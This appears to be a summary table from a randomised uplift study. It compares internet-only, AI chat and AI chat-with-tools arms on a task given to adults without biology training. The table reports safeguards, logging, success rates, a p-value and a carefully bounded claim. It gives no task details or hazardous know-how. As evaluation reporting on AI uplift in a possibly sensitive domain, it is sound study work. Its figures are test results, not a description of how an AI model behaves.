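| Safeguards | Same as in the public product; 6 of 746 people in the AI arms met a refusal |
| Interface | Same chat window in both AI arms, with the search and code buttons hidden in the chat arm |
| Limits | 2 million tokens per person; nobody reached the limit |
| Participants' own tools | Web browser, spreadsheet and Python in all three arms |
| AI in the internet-only arm | AI sites, search summaries and chat modes blocked; staff checked the blocks each morning |
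| Training | One hour on using AI for all three arms, including how to upload a file and ask for a search or a program |
| Logs | All messages, searches, pages opened, programs and outputs |
| Tool use in the tools arm | 301 people had at least one search, 214 had at least one program run, and 41 had neither |
| Faults | Search failed for three hours on 21 October, affecting nine people; the main analysis includes them |
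| Successes | Internet only, 14 of 71 (20%); chat, 131 of 373 (35%); chat with tools, 168 of 373 (45%) |
| Strength of evidence for tools | P value of about 0.006, which passes a 5% test but narrowly misses the 0.005 threshold |
| Not tested | Each tool separately, agents, other models, the model without safeguards |
| Claim | Among adults without biology training, the offer of search and code execution raised success at this task within five hours by an estimated 10 percentage points over chat alone (95% confidence interval 3 to 17). Claims about other tasks, models or tools need further evidence. |
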